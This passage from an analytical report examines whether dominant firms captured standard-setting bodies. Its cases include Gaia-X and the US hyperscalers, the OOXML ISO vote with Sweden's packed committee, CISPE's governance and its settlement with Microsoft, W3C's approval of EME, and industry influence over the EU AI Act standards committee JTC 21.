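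*European ambitions captured by American clouds* reaches a milder conclusion than its title suggests. It finds that Gaia-X changed its approach when it faced the dominant providers, and that it developed hybrid governance involving both political and private actors. It also finds that the association still pursues digital sovereignty in a broad sense, mainly through "compliance by design", which means building rules into services from the start. An organisation can adapt to powerful firms without those firms having caused the change, so the study's conclusion is compatible with capture but does not establish it.

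### What the association produces now

Gaia-X's main product is its Trust Framework, a system for checking claims about cloud and data services. A provider describes itself and its service in a machine-readable file and signs the file cryptographically, so others can confirm who wrote it and that nobody has altered it. The provider then submits the file to one of a network of clearing houses that run Gaia-X's software. If the description meets the rules, the clearing house issues a signed credential, which customers and computer systems can check automatically.

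Every service in the system must meet a minimum called Standard Compliance. Three optional labels set increasingly strict requirements above that minimum. An outside assessor must check the evidence for Labels 2 and 3, and only providers headquartered in the European Union can get Label 3. This rule is far more precise than the "European control" that Scaleway criticised in 2021, and it excludes American hyperscalers from the top label. They can still seek Standard Compliance, and a customer who looks only for Gaia-X compliance may not notice the difference between that and Label 3.

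In November 2022, CISPE members presented the first 176 compliant services. Three years later, a catalogue run by CISPE had more than 600 services, but they came from only 15 providers. Five providers, including OVHcloud and Cloud Temple, were the first to offer services with Label 3, the strictest label, about four years after Scaleway's complaint.

Gaia-X released version 3.0 of the framework, called "Danube", at its summit in Porto in November 2025. According to *Gaia-X Enters “Season Two” of Data Spaces and Digital Ecosystems*, a press release reposted by Daily Squib, Danube adds extensions for particular industries and regions. For example, a network of hospitals could add rules on patients' consent, and a Japanese network could refer to Japanese law. This flexibility should help the framework spread. It also moves Gaia-X further from its origins, since a framework that adapts to each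 country's law has no particular connection with European control.

The association is also trying to get its rules into formal standards. Gaia-X (2026) reported that it had become an official liaison to a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and to a committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC. If these committees adopt its work, Gaia-X's rules will affect firms that never joined. In June 2026 its management told members that "membership determines whether you consume trust or shape it," which is a fair description of why an incumbent would want to belong.

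Adoption has been slow. According to van der Beek's *Gaia-X en IDSA hopen op Duitse doorbraak dataspaces* (July 2026), Gaia-X and a partner organisation wanted data spaces to come into practical use faster and hoped that German industry would bring about a breakthrough. Some 400 people from more than 30 countries attended the Vienna summit that November, according to Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026). Gaia-X's *Draft Agenda* listed six speakers for a session on progress in adopting Gaia-X's tools. They came from deltaDAO, the electricity company EDF, the data-exchange firm Dawex, the Dutch research institute TNO, Airbus and Orange, all of which have seats on Gaia-X's board. Other projects appeared elsewhere on the programme, but the choice of speakers suggests that the most committed users are still largely the organisations that run the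 association.

Membership has also shrunk. It grew from 310 in November 2021 to more than 350 at the end of 2022, but had fallen to just over 240 by April 2025 (Gaia-X, 2025), close to its level after the March 2021 announcement. Nextcloud, a German company whose open-source software competes with Microsoft's office tools, left in 2025. Clever Cloud had suggested in 2021 that it would be revealing if European companies left while American and Asian ones stayed. Scaleway and Nextcloud fit that pattern, but they account for only two of more than a hundred departures, and many of the other members that left may have decided the fee was no longer worth paying.

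By late 2026 the association was changing direction again. El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026) reported that Gaia-X, with a new chief executive and the EU's recovery funds running out, had pushed back its promise to connect data spaces with one another. It planned to spend 2027 putting its existing technology into use and applying it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Interoperability had been one of Gaia-X's founding aims, and the association had still listed interoperability between data spaces among its priorities that June.

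### Catena-X and the data spaces

The best-known project to grow up around Gaia-X is Catena-X, a network in which carmakers and their suppliers exchange data, for example on where parts come from. Carmakers had a practical reason to join, because a car's parts come from a long chain of suppliers, and each firm in the chain needs information from the others. In November 2022 the trade press reported that T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, would validate companies joining Catena-X and check their self-descriptions, the same kind of machine-readable statement that Gaia-X's framework uses.

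Catena-X shows that an industry with a shared problem can put ideas from Gaia-X to use. However, a data space does not require a European cloud. A supplier can describe its parts in a common format and control who sees the data while keeping all of it on a server rented from Amazon. The network may help a small supplier depend less on one large customer's software, but it leaves both companies as dependent on their cloud provider as before.

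### European providers' share of the market

People who think Gaia-X failed often point to the falling market share of European cloud providers, but published figures for the fall differ. Bonfiglio said the share fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020. Scaleway, citing the analysts Synergy Research Group, said it fell from 27% to "well under 16%" between 2017 and 2021, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google together holding about 70% of the European market. The two sets of figures may cover different markets, since Bonfiglio's final figure is lower even though it is for an earlier year.

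The decline is weak evidence of capture on either set of figures. All of the decline that Bonfiglio described, and most of the period that Scaleway described, came before the association legally existed. Gaia-X had no compliant services until November 2022, so its rules are very unlikely to have driven many customers away from European providers before then.

European providers' sales can grow while their market share falls. Scaleway wrote that the market was growing by as much as 30% to 40% a year. At 30%, it would have nearly tripled in four years, and European providers would have increased their sales by about 70% even as their share fell from 27% to 16%. The hyperscalers grew much faster. The decline would be evidence against them in this case only if it sped up after they joined Gaia-X, at least partly because of what they did there.

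### Whether incumbents captured Gaia-X

Part of the public purpose stated at Gaia-X's launch was clear enough to judge the project by. Customers were supposed to gain portability, interoperability and more control over their data. The larger hope of a European rival to Amazon is a poor standard because only some members shared it.

The project also moved away from that purpose and has not returned to it. El Español reports that the association first replaced its plan for a large federated cloud with a common framework for exchanging data, then postponed its promise to connect data spaces. Its rules on lock-in relied partly on codes that the largest providers had barely signed. However, the top label now excludes the hyperscalers because of where they are headquartered, which is hard to explain if they controlled the drafting.

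There is much less evidence that incumbents caused the shift. Scaleway and Bonfiglio disagree about admission, but both say that powerful interests weakened the work. Neither identifies a deleted clause, a decisive vote or a hyperscaler's threat to leave. The only documented threat to leave came from Scaleway. In the American dispute over plastic conduit, by contrast, the evidence included a list of 230 recruits and a record of who had paid for them.

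Other factors would explain much of this outcome. The members wanted different things, the association could not compel anyone to follow its rules, and many of its industrial members were satisfied customers of the American clouds. Gaia-X never had a company that could sell a federated service. Andromède, the earlier French plan, relied on domestic firms and had far more public money for building data centres, but also failed. Excluding the hyperscalers from Gaia-X might have produced stricter rules sooner, but it would not have given European providers the customers or capital they lacked.

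Capture is therefore unproven, though a weak form is plausible, particularly in the rules on switching. A researcher might find better evidence by comparing the versions of its policy rules that Gaia-X released for public consultation, to see which requirements disappeared. The committees' records of comments, if they survive, would show who asked for the changes. If requirements on exit costs disappeared after Amazon or Microsoft objected, and nobody gave a technical reason, the case would look much more like capture.

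Strong capture would also require that Europe would have been better off without Gaia-X. Scaleway came close to arguing this in 2021, when it warned that another voluntary scheme would only preserve the status quo and that customers needed "hard law". But the EU was negotiating the Digital Markets Act, its law on the largest online platforms, at the same time, so Gaia-X did not stop it from regulating large technology firms. The more visible loss was engineers' time at firms like Scaleway, which had few engineers to spare.

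## Control through votes, board seats and trade associations

Influence is easier to trace in votes than in the large volume of committee proposals that Scaleway described at Gaia-X, because votes are counted. The most detailed record comes from the fight over Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format that Microsoft Office has used since its 2007 version. National standards bodies rejected it as an international standard in September 2007 and approved it in March 2008.

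A file format determines whether one company's program can open a document saved in another's. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had a standard for office documents, the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which several of Microsoft's rivals supported. A public buyer who insisted on an ISO standard would therefore have had a reason to leave Microsoft Office, unless Microsoft's own format, OOXML, became a standard too.

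### The fast track and its two thresholds

Microsoft's format reached ISO through Ecma International, an industry association that writes standards. Ecma adopted the format, then submitted it to JTC 1, the information technology committee that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under JTC 1's fast-track procedure, national standards bodies vote on a finished text instead of drafting one together, as they usually would. They have five months to vote and can attach comments. The text is then amended at a meeting in response to the comments, and the national bodies have 30 days to change their votes.

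Bodies from 104 countries could vote on OOXML, according to the ISO announcement reproduced in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), but the votes of the 41 participating members of JTC 1 counted for more. Approval required at least two thirds of those members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all national votes against. The draft failed both tests the first time, as the results quoted in Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* show, but ISO (2008) announced that it had passed both on reconsideration.

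| | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members' votes in favour | at least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| All national votes against | at most 25% | 26% | 14% |

Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) presented the lost ballot as a success, citing support from 51 countries and 74% of the qualified votes. The percentage is accurate, but it covers all the countries. Members with a formal commitment to JTC 1's work were much less supportive than the rest. The draft missed the first threshold, which counted only their votes, by almost 14 percentage points, and the second by one.

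Abstentions count towards neither threshold. In the final tally of participating members, 24 voted yes, 8 voted no and 9 abstained, according to BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval*. The 24 supporters made up 75% of the votes cast but only 59% of the participating members. Under a two-thirds rule, each no vote takes two yes votes to offset, so persuading one opponent to abstain helps as much as gaining two supporters. With eight members against, 16 in favour would have been enough. The draft would have failed if three supporters had voted no.

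A country can also change its voting class. Edge (2007), in *OOXML loses a battle*, reported that eleven countries did so at the last minute before the first ballot. A country that becomes a participating member gains a vote on the first threshold, which has fewer voters and a higher bar. If all eleven moved up, they made up more than a quarter of the participating members. Some may have changed class because their own ministries used the format, but letting countries choose their class after the ballot opened was an obvious weakness.

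### How Sweden's vote changed

Each national body has one vote, however divided its own members are. The American committee approved the amended text by eleven votes to four, according to NIST, the US standards agency, which voted in favour. The four opposing votes had no effect on the international count. A small national committee's vote counts as much as a large one's, and opponents on a small committee are much easier to outnumber.

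The committee at the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) grew from 9 members to 34 shortly before its August 2007 vote on OOXML, according to IDM's *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote*. It voted 25 to 6 in favour, with 3 abstentions, and none of the original nine members voted yes. Linux Magazine's *Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden* reported that FFII, a campaign group, counted 23 late arrivals and said about 20 of them were Microsoft partners, which are independent companies that sell Microsoft's products or build on them. IDM reported that all 23 were partners.

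The rules allowed companies to join late. A small company paid 2,000 kronor for membership and 15,000 for a place in the working group, about $2,300 in total, an SIS spokeswoman said in The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007). At that price, 23 small companies could have joined for roughly $52,000. The steel firms in the American conduit case spent about twice as much to pack one meeting of a private association, while the Swedish committee was deciding a country's vote.

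SIS allowed each enterprise one vote, but such a rule can at most stop a company from casting extra votes through its own subsidiaries. Microsoft's partner firms each had their own vote, even though their business might depend on good relations with Microsoft. The Local also reported that Microsoft had offered "market assistance" to companies that promised to vote in favour. Microsoft's standards director, Jason Matusow, blamed an e-mail that one employee had sent to two partners, according to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007). In *Open XML*, a blog post about the vote, Microsoft accepted that its local team had encouraged partners to join, but said that offering to pay their fees would have broken its own policy. It added that IBM had called many of the same partners to urge them to join and vote no. The SIS spokeswoman agreed that companies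 on both sides had joined very late.

Within days SIS annulled the vote, and Sweden abstained in the international ballot. The official reason, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*, was that one company had voted twice. SIS therefore never ruled that recruiting voters was improper. Such a ruling would have been awkward, because a committee that admits any company willing to pay comes close to the unrestricted participation recommended in European competition guidelines.

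The recruits could not have changed the international result. Microsoft's own figures imply that about 69 votes counted in September 2007 and that about 18 of them were against. If Sweden had voted yes, nearly 26% of the votes would still have been against, and approval among participating members was far below two thirds.

### Whether Microsoft captured the process

When the approval became official, opponents of the format issued a press release headed "ISO captured by vendor Microsoft", which is listed in the references of EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO*. The best alternative explanation for the approval is that the text had improved. National bodies had submitted 3,500 comments on the first draft, and the meeting that followed amended it. ABC News' *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML* reported that the Czech Republic, Denmark and Finland, which had earlier opposed the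 draft or abstained, then switched to yes. Microsoft said the result proved that "the consensus-building process worked."

Microsoft's other defence was that large firms also backed the rival format, ODF. IBM and Sun Microsystems both supported it and used it in their own office programs, and ABC News noted that the committees advising national bodies typically included people from many of the competing companies. IBM and Sun stood to gain if public buyers accepted only ODF, so their votes against OOXML were as self-interested as Microsoft's votes for it. But they were challenging Microsoft, the incumbent in office software. Their victory would have given customers more reason to consider other programs, whereas Microsoft's gave its existing customers a reason to stay.

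Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval. The appeals failed to win enough support on the two boards that oversee technical work at ISO and its partner organisation, IEC, according to the announcement reprinted in Thomasnet's *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard*. ISO published the standard later in 2008. It has a strict version and a transitional one, which keeps features that older Office documents need. Microsoft Office has normally saved .docx and .xlsx files in the transitional version. Since then, two international standards have covered the same kinds of document, so a buyer can ask for "an international standard" without asking any supplier to change.

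On the four-part test, the Swedish case provides good evidence that an incumbent acted and that one committee's position shifted, although SIS reversed that shift within a week. Microsoft clearly gained from the international approval, but it is uncertain what caused it. Proving capture would require showing that recruits, rather than the amendments, changed the votes of several of the countries that switched in 2008.

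The fast track helped Microsoft even where nobody packed a committee, because the national bodies started from a text describing a product already on sale. They could correct or reject that text, but they could hardly design something else.

### A European association with Amazon on its board

Cloud Infrastructure Services Providers in Europe (CISPE) counted votes much more carefully than the Swedish committee did. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, helped found it in 2016. An AWS biography says that Stéphane Ducable, the company's head of policy for the region, represented Amazon on the CISPE board until 2025. CISPE's *Articles of Association* (2018) made a provider eligible to join if it served customers in the European Economic Area and let them keep their data there. The provider did not have to be European, but the board could refuse any applicant without giving a reason.

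Only one company in each corporate group could be a voting member. Its sister companies could join as "adherents", which had no vote but could attend the general assembly and take part in working groups. Amazon could therefore bring several companies into the discussion but had only one vote.

Founders had more power than their votes alone gave them. The board had between five and ten directors, and at least five had to be candidates of the founding members. When a founder's director left, the same founder put forward the candidates to replace them. Changing the articles required the agreement of two thirds of the members and at least half of the founders taking part. A founder that resigned could pass its status to another company in its group. These rules also protected the European founders, but they gave Amazon a nearly permanent seat in an association that represented its smaller competitors.

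The board also had a counterweight, because by 2022 its decisions needed a double majority of European members and small or medium-sized ones, according to CISPE (2022). The 2018 articles counted companies with up to 5,000 employees as small or medium-sized, whereas the EU's usual limit is 250. Amazon held one of eight board seats, so it could argue for a position but not win a vote against the European companies.

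### One seat, many members

A trade association can join a consortium, and its representative may then hold a board seat that some of its own members cannot. Stupp (2020) reported in *European Cloud-Computing Initiative Limits U.S. Companies' Role* that American firms had no vote on choosing managers or naming committee members because Gaia-X kept them off its board. In June 2021, Gaia-X's members elected the secretary general of the trade association CISPE to that board while Amazon sat on CISPE's own board. ITPro's *Gaia-X* described CISPE and Bitkom as also representing the interests of firms like Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

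How far CISPE carried Amazon's views into Gaia-X depends on how CISPE settled its positions. Under its 2018 articles, directors were to seek consensus first and keep objecting only when a "highly important interest" was at stake. If they could not agree, the chair could call a vote, which needed a two-thirds majority. Amazon could therefore ask the other directors to soften a position before it came to a vote. Nobody has published a CISPE instruction to its Gaia-X delegate showing this, and the European majority could always have overruled Amazon.

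Associations can also give companies more representation than their own seats provide. When DigitalEurope won a seat in the same election, seven of its members also won seats, according to DIGITALEUROPE (2021). Together the eight held a third of the 24 elected seats. One of the seven members was Bitkom, also an association, so a German company in Bitkom could be represented by its own director and by those of Bitkom and DigitalEurope.

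### CISPE's dispute with Microsoft

In 2022 CISPE complained to the European Commission about Microsoft's software licences, under which Microsoft charged customers more to run its software on certain rival clouds. The complaint suited Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud rival, but it also suited many of the European providers, so it is weak evidence that Amazon was running the association.

The July 2024 settlement is better evidence that Amazon did not control CISPE. Foley (2024) reported that it excluded AWS, Google and Alibaba, so it did nothing about the higher prices on Amazon's cloud. An association that Amazon controlled is unlikely to have agreed to this. Foley also reported that the settlement barred CISPE and its members from bringing new competition cases against Microsoft over the matter, or supporting similar ones, and that Microsoft had allegedly paid CISPE $22 million.

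That sum, about €20 million, was very large for CISPE. The 2018 articles capped a member's normal fee at €40,000 a year. Even if each had paid that maximum, the 38 members it had before Microsoft joined would have needed 13 years to contribute as much. Three months after the settlement, CISPE (2024) announced new campaigning funds, and its secretary general spoke of "financial security". CISPE also raised the share of board seats reserved for small and medium-sized European companies from 50% to 75%.

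Microsoft joined CISPE in January 2025 as a non-voting adherent. Amazon opposed its admission, but the board outvoted it, according to a CISPE spokesperson quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to become latest member of CISPE*. The following month, the general assembly reserved all board seats for European companies and reduced large non-European providers to adherents, so Amazon lost its vote too. CISPE (2025) announced the change and said that nobody had opposed it. The threshold is €10 billion in annual cloud sales, so the rule applies to the hyperscalers but not to smaller foreign firms. AWS left the board but stayed in the association.

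### What a member without a vote can still do

CISPE has narrowed the adherents' role since 2018. Its members page now describes them as observers who have no vote and cannot take part in certain activities. For Amazon, losing its board seat matters more than losing its vote in the assembly, because the board decides who may join and which initiatives to pursue. However, Amazon had been unable to keep Microsoft out even when it held that seat.

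CISPE appears to have remained willing to act against the interests of its largest adherents. When it took away Amazon's vote, it also created a committee on sovereignty and strategic autonomy, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS leaves CISPE board as organization pushes for European only leadership*. Heise online's *Sharp criticism of the EU framework for cloud sovereignty* reported that CISPE also attacked an EU scoring system for cloud sovereignty, partly because it feared that American hyperscalers would score better than European providers. The board might have found it harder to agree on this criticism if Amazon had still been a member.

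Microsoft's most valuable influence over CISPE, though, did not depend on membership. Six months before it joined, Microsoft obtained the promise not to sue in return for money and better licence terms. In July 2025, another agreement let qualified CISPE members offer Microsoft software on a pay-as-you-go basis, at prices closer to those on Microsoft's own cloud. CISPE can keep Microsoft from voting, but its members still have to buy from Microsoft because their customers want its software. Members whose prices depend on the next licence agreement have a reason to be careful about what CISPE says.

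## Control through committee work in standards bodies

Standards bodies usually vote late in the process, after someone has supplied the first text, written the drafts and dealt with most of the objections. A firm that does this work may not need to win the vote to shape the standard.

### How a committee writes a standard

The committee procedure for writing standards began in engineering societies at the end of the 19th century. Yates and Murphy, two scholars of standardisation, describe technical committees that work towards consensus on a text, which firms then adopt voluntarily. When a committee takes on a proposed standard, it appoints an editor, who assembles members' suggested wording into a working draft and revises it as the committee argues.

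At the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, the draft then goes to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even if they don't belong to a national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee meets to resolve the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote. By contrast, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no formal members and decides by rough consensus among individual participants, according to Standards Law's *Governance, Process, And Getting Things Done*.

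Members with more time for committee work have an advantage from the first draft, even where everyone has an equal say. In *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that committees often start with an empty page and a call for contributions. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said. A large company can submit its internal rules almost unchanged, whereas a charity would have to write something from scratch.

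Resolving the comments takes even longer. If a draft receives 1,000 comments and the committee spends five minutes on each, the work takes 83 hours, or about ten working days. A company can pay an engineer to attend all ten days, but few volunteers can spare the time.

An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If one of five writers on a 100-member committee works for a particular firm, that firm has 1% of the seats but does perhaps a fifth of the writing. Small firms seldom pay for this much attendance, for the reasons Olson gave, and Scaleway's complaint about Gaia-X was largely that it could not keep up. However, a committee without paid engineers might never finish a standard.

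### Commercial participation and delay at the IETF

The IETF is unusually easy to study because its working groups do much of their work on public e-mail lists. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) used IETF records from 1993 to 2003 to explain why standard setting slowed as the internet grew commercially.

Simcoe measured how commercial each group was by how many of the messages to its e-mail list came from company addresses rather than university ones. For comparison, Simcoe used documents that the IETF published as information or experiments rather than as standards. These go through much of the same process, but firms have less reason to fight over them. If harder technology or overworked reviewers had caused all the delay, both kinds of document should have slowed down similarly.

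Simcoe linked the slowdown in standards to the internet's rapid commercialisation, which had created conflicts over who would gain from them. The comparison is more convincing than a simple correlation between the number of companies and the length of delays, but it cannot rule out every other cause, because companies probably send more people to the groups whose problems are both the most valuable and the hardest.

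A committee can be slower to agree without being captured. The delay may occur because five rivals each want a different design, which suggests that none of them controls the committee. Simcoe's data measure how much companies took part, but not whether an incumbent caused the delay or gained from it.

### Copy protection in the web browser

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, had a more bitter dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). Film studios and streaming services use digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts what viewers can do with a film. InfoQ (2017) described EME as a way for browsers to play DRM-protected films in their own video players. Web pages use EME's shared set of commands to request a decryption key and start playback. A separate module decrypts the film, and the standard does not cover how that module works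 internally. A new browser can therefore follow EME fully and still be unable to play a protected film until a module's owner grants a licence.

Employees of Google, Microsoft and Netflix edited the specification. Google and Microsoft made major browsers and Netflix was the best-known streaming service, so they had both the expertise and the most to gain. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017), a hostile account, says W3C allowed no real debate after the Motion Picture Association of America, a fairly new member, insisted on DRM with strong support from Netflix.

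The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, belonged to W3C and objected formally after the consortium took on the project in 2013. When the objection failed, EFF offered to stop opposing EME if W3C's members promised not to sue under laws against breaking DRM unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. These laws, which exist in the United States and in similar form in Europe, can make it illegal to break DRM even if nobody copies a film, so a researcher who looks for security flaws in a decryption module risks a lawsuit. Under EFF's proposal, studios could still have sued pirates, but they could not have sued a researcher merely for breaking DRM.

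W3C did not adopt the promise. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and W3C's director, approved EME in July 2017, and EFF appealed. In the members' vote in September, 108 supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained, according to W3C. About 65% of the votes cast were in favour and 35% against, so EME would have failed both of the thresholds that ISO applied to Microsoft's document format, which were at least two thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against. In Day Against DRM's *W3C sells out the Web with EME*, campaigners against the standard complain that W3C's process has no fixed definition of consensus. EFF resigned from W3C that September.

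Defenders argued that browsers would have shipped the technology anyway. W3C cannot force a company to remove a feature, and if it had refused to help, the studios could have kept using plug-ins or moved their viewers to separate apps. Berners-Lee wrote that EME was "a better alternative for users than other platforms", for reasons including security, privacy and accessibility. When W3C announced the finished standard, it said hundreds of millions of people were already using EME on services like Netflix, so browser makers had clearly shipped it before the vote.

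This is a good answer to people who wanted W3C to keep DRM off the web, but a poor one to those who wanted a promise to protect researchers. EFF's resignation letter said W3C had lent the project "its patent pool, its staff support, and its moral authority", all of which it could have withheld. The large members probably valued these, since they spent four years on the standard. They might still have walked out rather than sign, leaving users without a common standard or protection for researchers.

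The refusal of the promise is therefore more likely to be a case of capture than EME itself. But W3C's purpose of an open web is too vague to settle the matter, because both sides claimed to be defending it.

### Why European AI standards carry legal weight

Companies can ignore a harmonised standard, as browser makers can ignore W3C, but they give up a legal advantage if they do. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write such a standard in support of a law and, if it approves the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that meet the standard then get a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that complies in some other way has to show for itself that its product meets those requirements.

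The presumption is especially valuable under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because the Act's wording is general. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level, and most assess their own systems. The standards supply the detail, so whoever writes them helps decide how thoroughly a company must look for bias and what it must do when it finds some. Earlier harmonised standards mostly covered matters like the flammability of toys. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two academics cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use such standards as proof of respect for fundamental rights.

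CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, for this work in 2021. The Commission did not give the job to ETSI, the third European standards body, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate ETSI.

Experts draft the texts in JTC 21's working groups, and national standards bodies vote on them. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One experienced participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to make much the same point, and turned out to "have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the national committee's agreed position, but can influence it beforehand.

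### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who identified themselves as members or were identified as members by others.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
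| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group added the first two rows together and concluded that industry held 55% of the places. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American companies, the same number as came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four representatives each.

Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every person's membership, and the Commission put the true number of experts at more than 200. With exactly 200 experts, the industry share would be 39% if none of the 57 missing experts came from industry and about 68% if all of them did. The sample also probably contains too many consultants, because they use LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants mostly don't, though the group saw no reason to suspect bias in who advertised their membership.

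In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority, called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society was much better represented than in work on other safety laws. But a year later, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 JTC 21 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

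The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, depending on how each classified consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them as industry because companies may be paying them and they do not have to name their clients. JTC 21's survey may have let them describe themselves as independent. Classified that way, Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would be 62% non-corporate. Outsiders cannot check how the survey classified consultants, because only participants and a few officials can open the platform that holds the results.

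The Commission also pointed out that an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management, two of the most important subjects. This weakens the claim that large firms run the committee, although a group's leader does not necessarily write its text. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who come from the business side of the debate, nevertheless reported that participation and influence in the standards committees were both imbalanced. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association.

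### The argument over a ready-made standard

One dispute in JTC 21 is documented well enough to trace a particular text. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for building a product and keeping it up to standard. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. The Microsoft employee who had edited it became the editor for this subject in JTC 21. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pressed hard for the AI Act to rely on this existing standard too.

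Part of the trouble was that the international standard defined risk as something that happens to an organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people. Under the standard's definition, a company whose hiring software ranks women too low could weigh the harm to applicants against the profit it would lose by fixing the software. The Act requires the company to reduce the risk to applicants to an acceptable level, whatever the effect on its profits. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, also objected that ISO/IEC 42001 dealt with organisations and their processes, whereas the Act regulates products.

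The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest. The European Commission separately ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC then published a different standard, EN 18286, so the large firms did not get the outcome they had reportedly pushed for. Editing the drafts in both committees was not enough to secure that outcome, at least when officials were checking the drafts against a law.

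Companies can also influence European standards less conspicuously, through international standards. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones, according to the committee's progress chart. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of the international texts, and six of those editors worked for companies. A clause from such a text can pass into European law without anyone in JTC 21 having to propose it.

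### Late standards and a later law

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some participants suspected large firms of stalling to keep the work at the international level, but cited no document or decision as evidence. There were other reasons for the delay. The Commission sent its first request in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their structure and level of detail.

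In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to speed up its work by forming a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The experts with the most time to be active are often those whose employers pay for it, so the decision may have left even more of the writing to them. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reports that leaders of several of the AI standards asked for the consensus process to be restored.

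EN 18286 became the first finished standard for the AI Act in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one of the first in a larger set of standards that will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The boards had wanted the delayed standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

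Meanwhile, the EU postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to explain. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, 16 months later than before, and from August 2028 to a second group (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cites the late standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons.

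Every provider of a high-risk system gained from the postponement, including the start-ups that would have struggled most with the old date. Kilian and colleagues estimated that companies need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. The people the Act protects, such as job applicants, lost out because they must wait longer for that protection. The postponement would have suited an incumbent that wanted delay, but a committee that was simply slow would have produced the same result.

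### What would settle the question

Counting a committee's participants shows who could have influenced a text, but not who did. To find that out, a researcher would have to record who proposed each change and who was paying them, then check whether the change reached the next draft. Acceptance rates alone would mislead, because a firm might get fifty grammar corrections accepted but fail to change the definition of risk, or it might change the definition because its engineers were right. The researcher would therefore also have to judge how each change affected companies' duties and whether the committee had a technical reason for accepting it. Even then, the record would leave out changes that people never proposed because they expected the committee to reject them.

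The IETF's public lists make much of this possible, but JTC 21's rules prevent it. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating organisations, and their platform records which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The European Commission (2025) defended this, citing data protection and copyright, and noted that anyone interested could ask to join through a national standards body. It later argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

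Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's supervision, so she did not decide whether large firms had shaped the standards.

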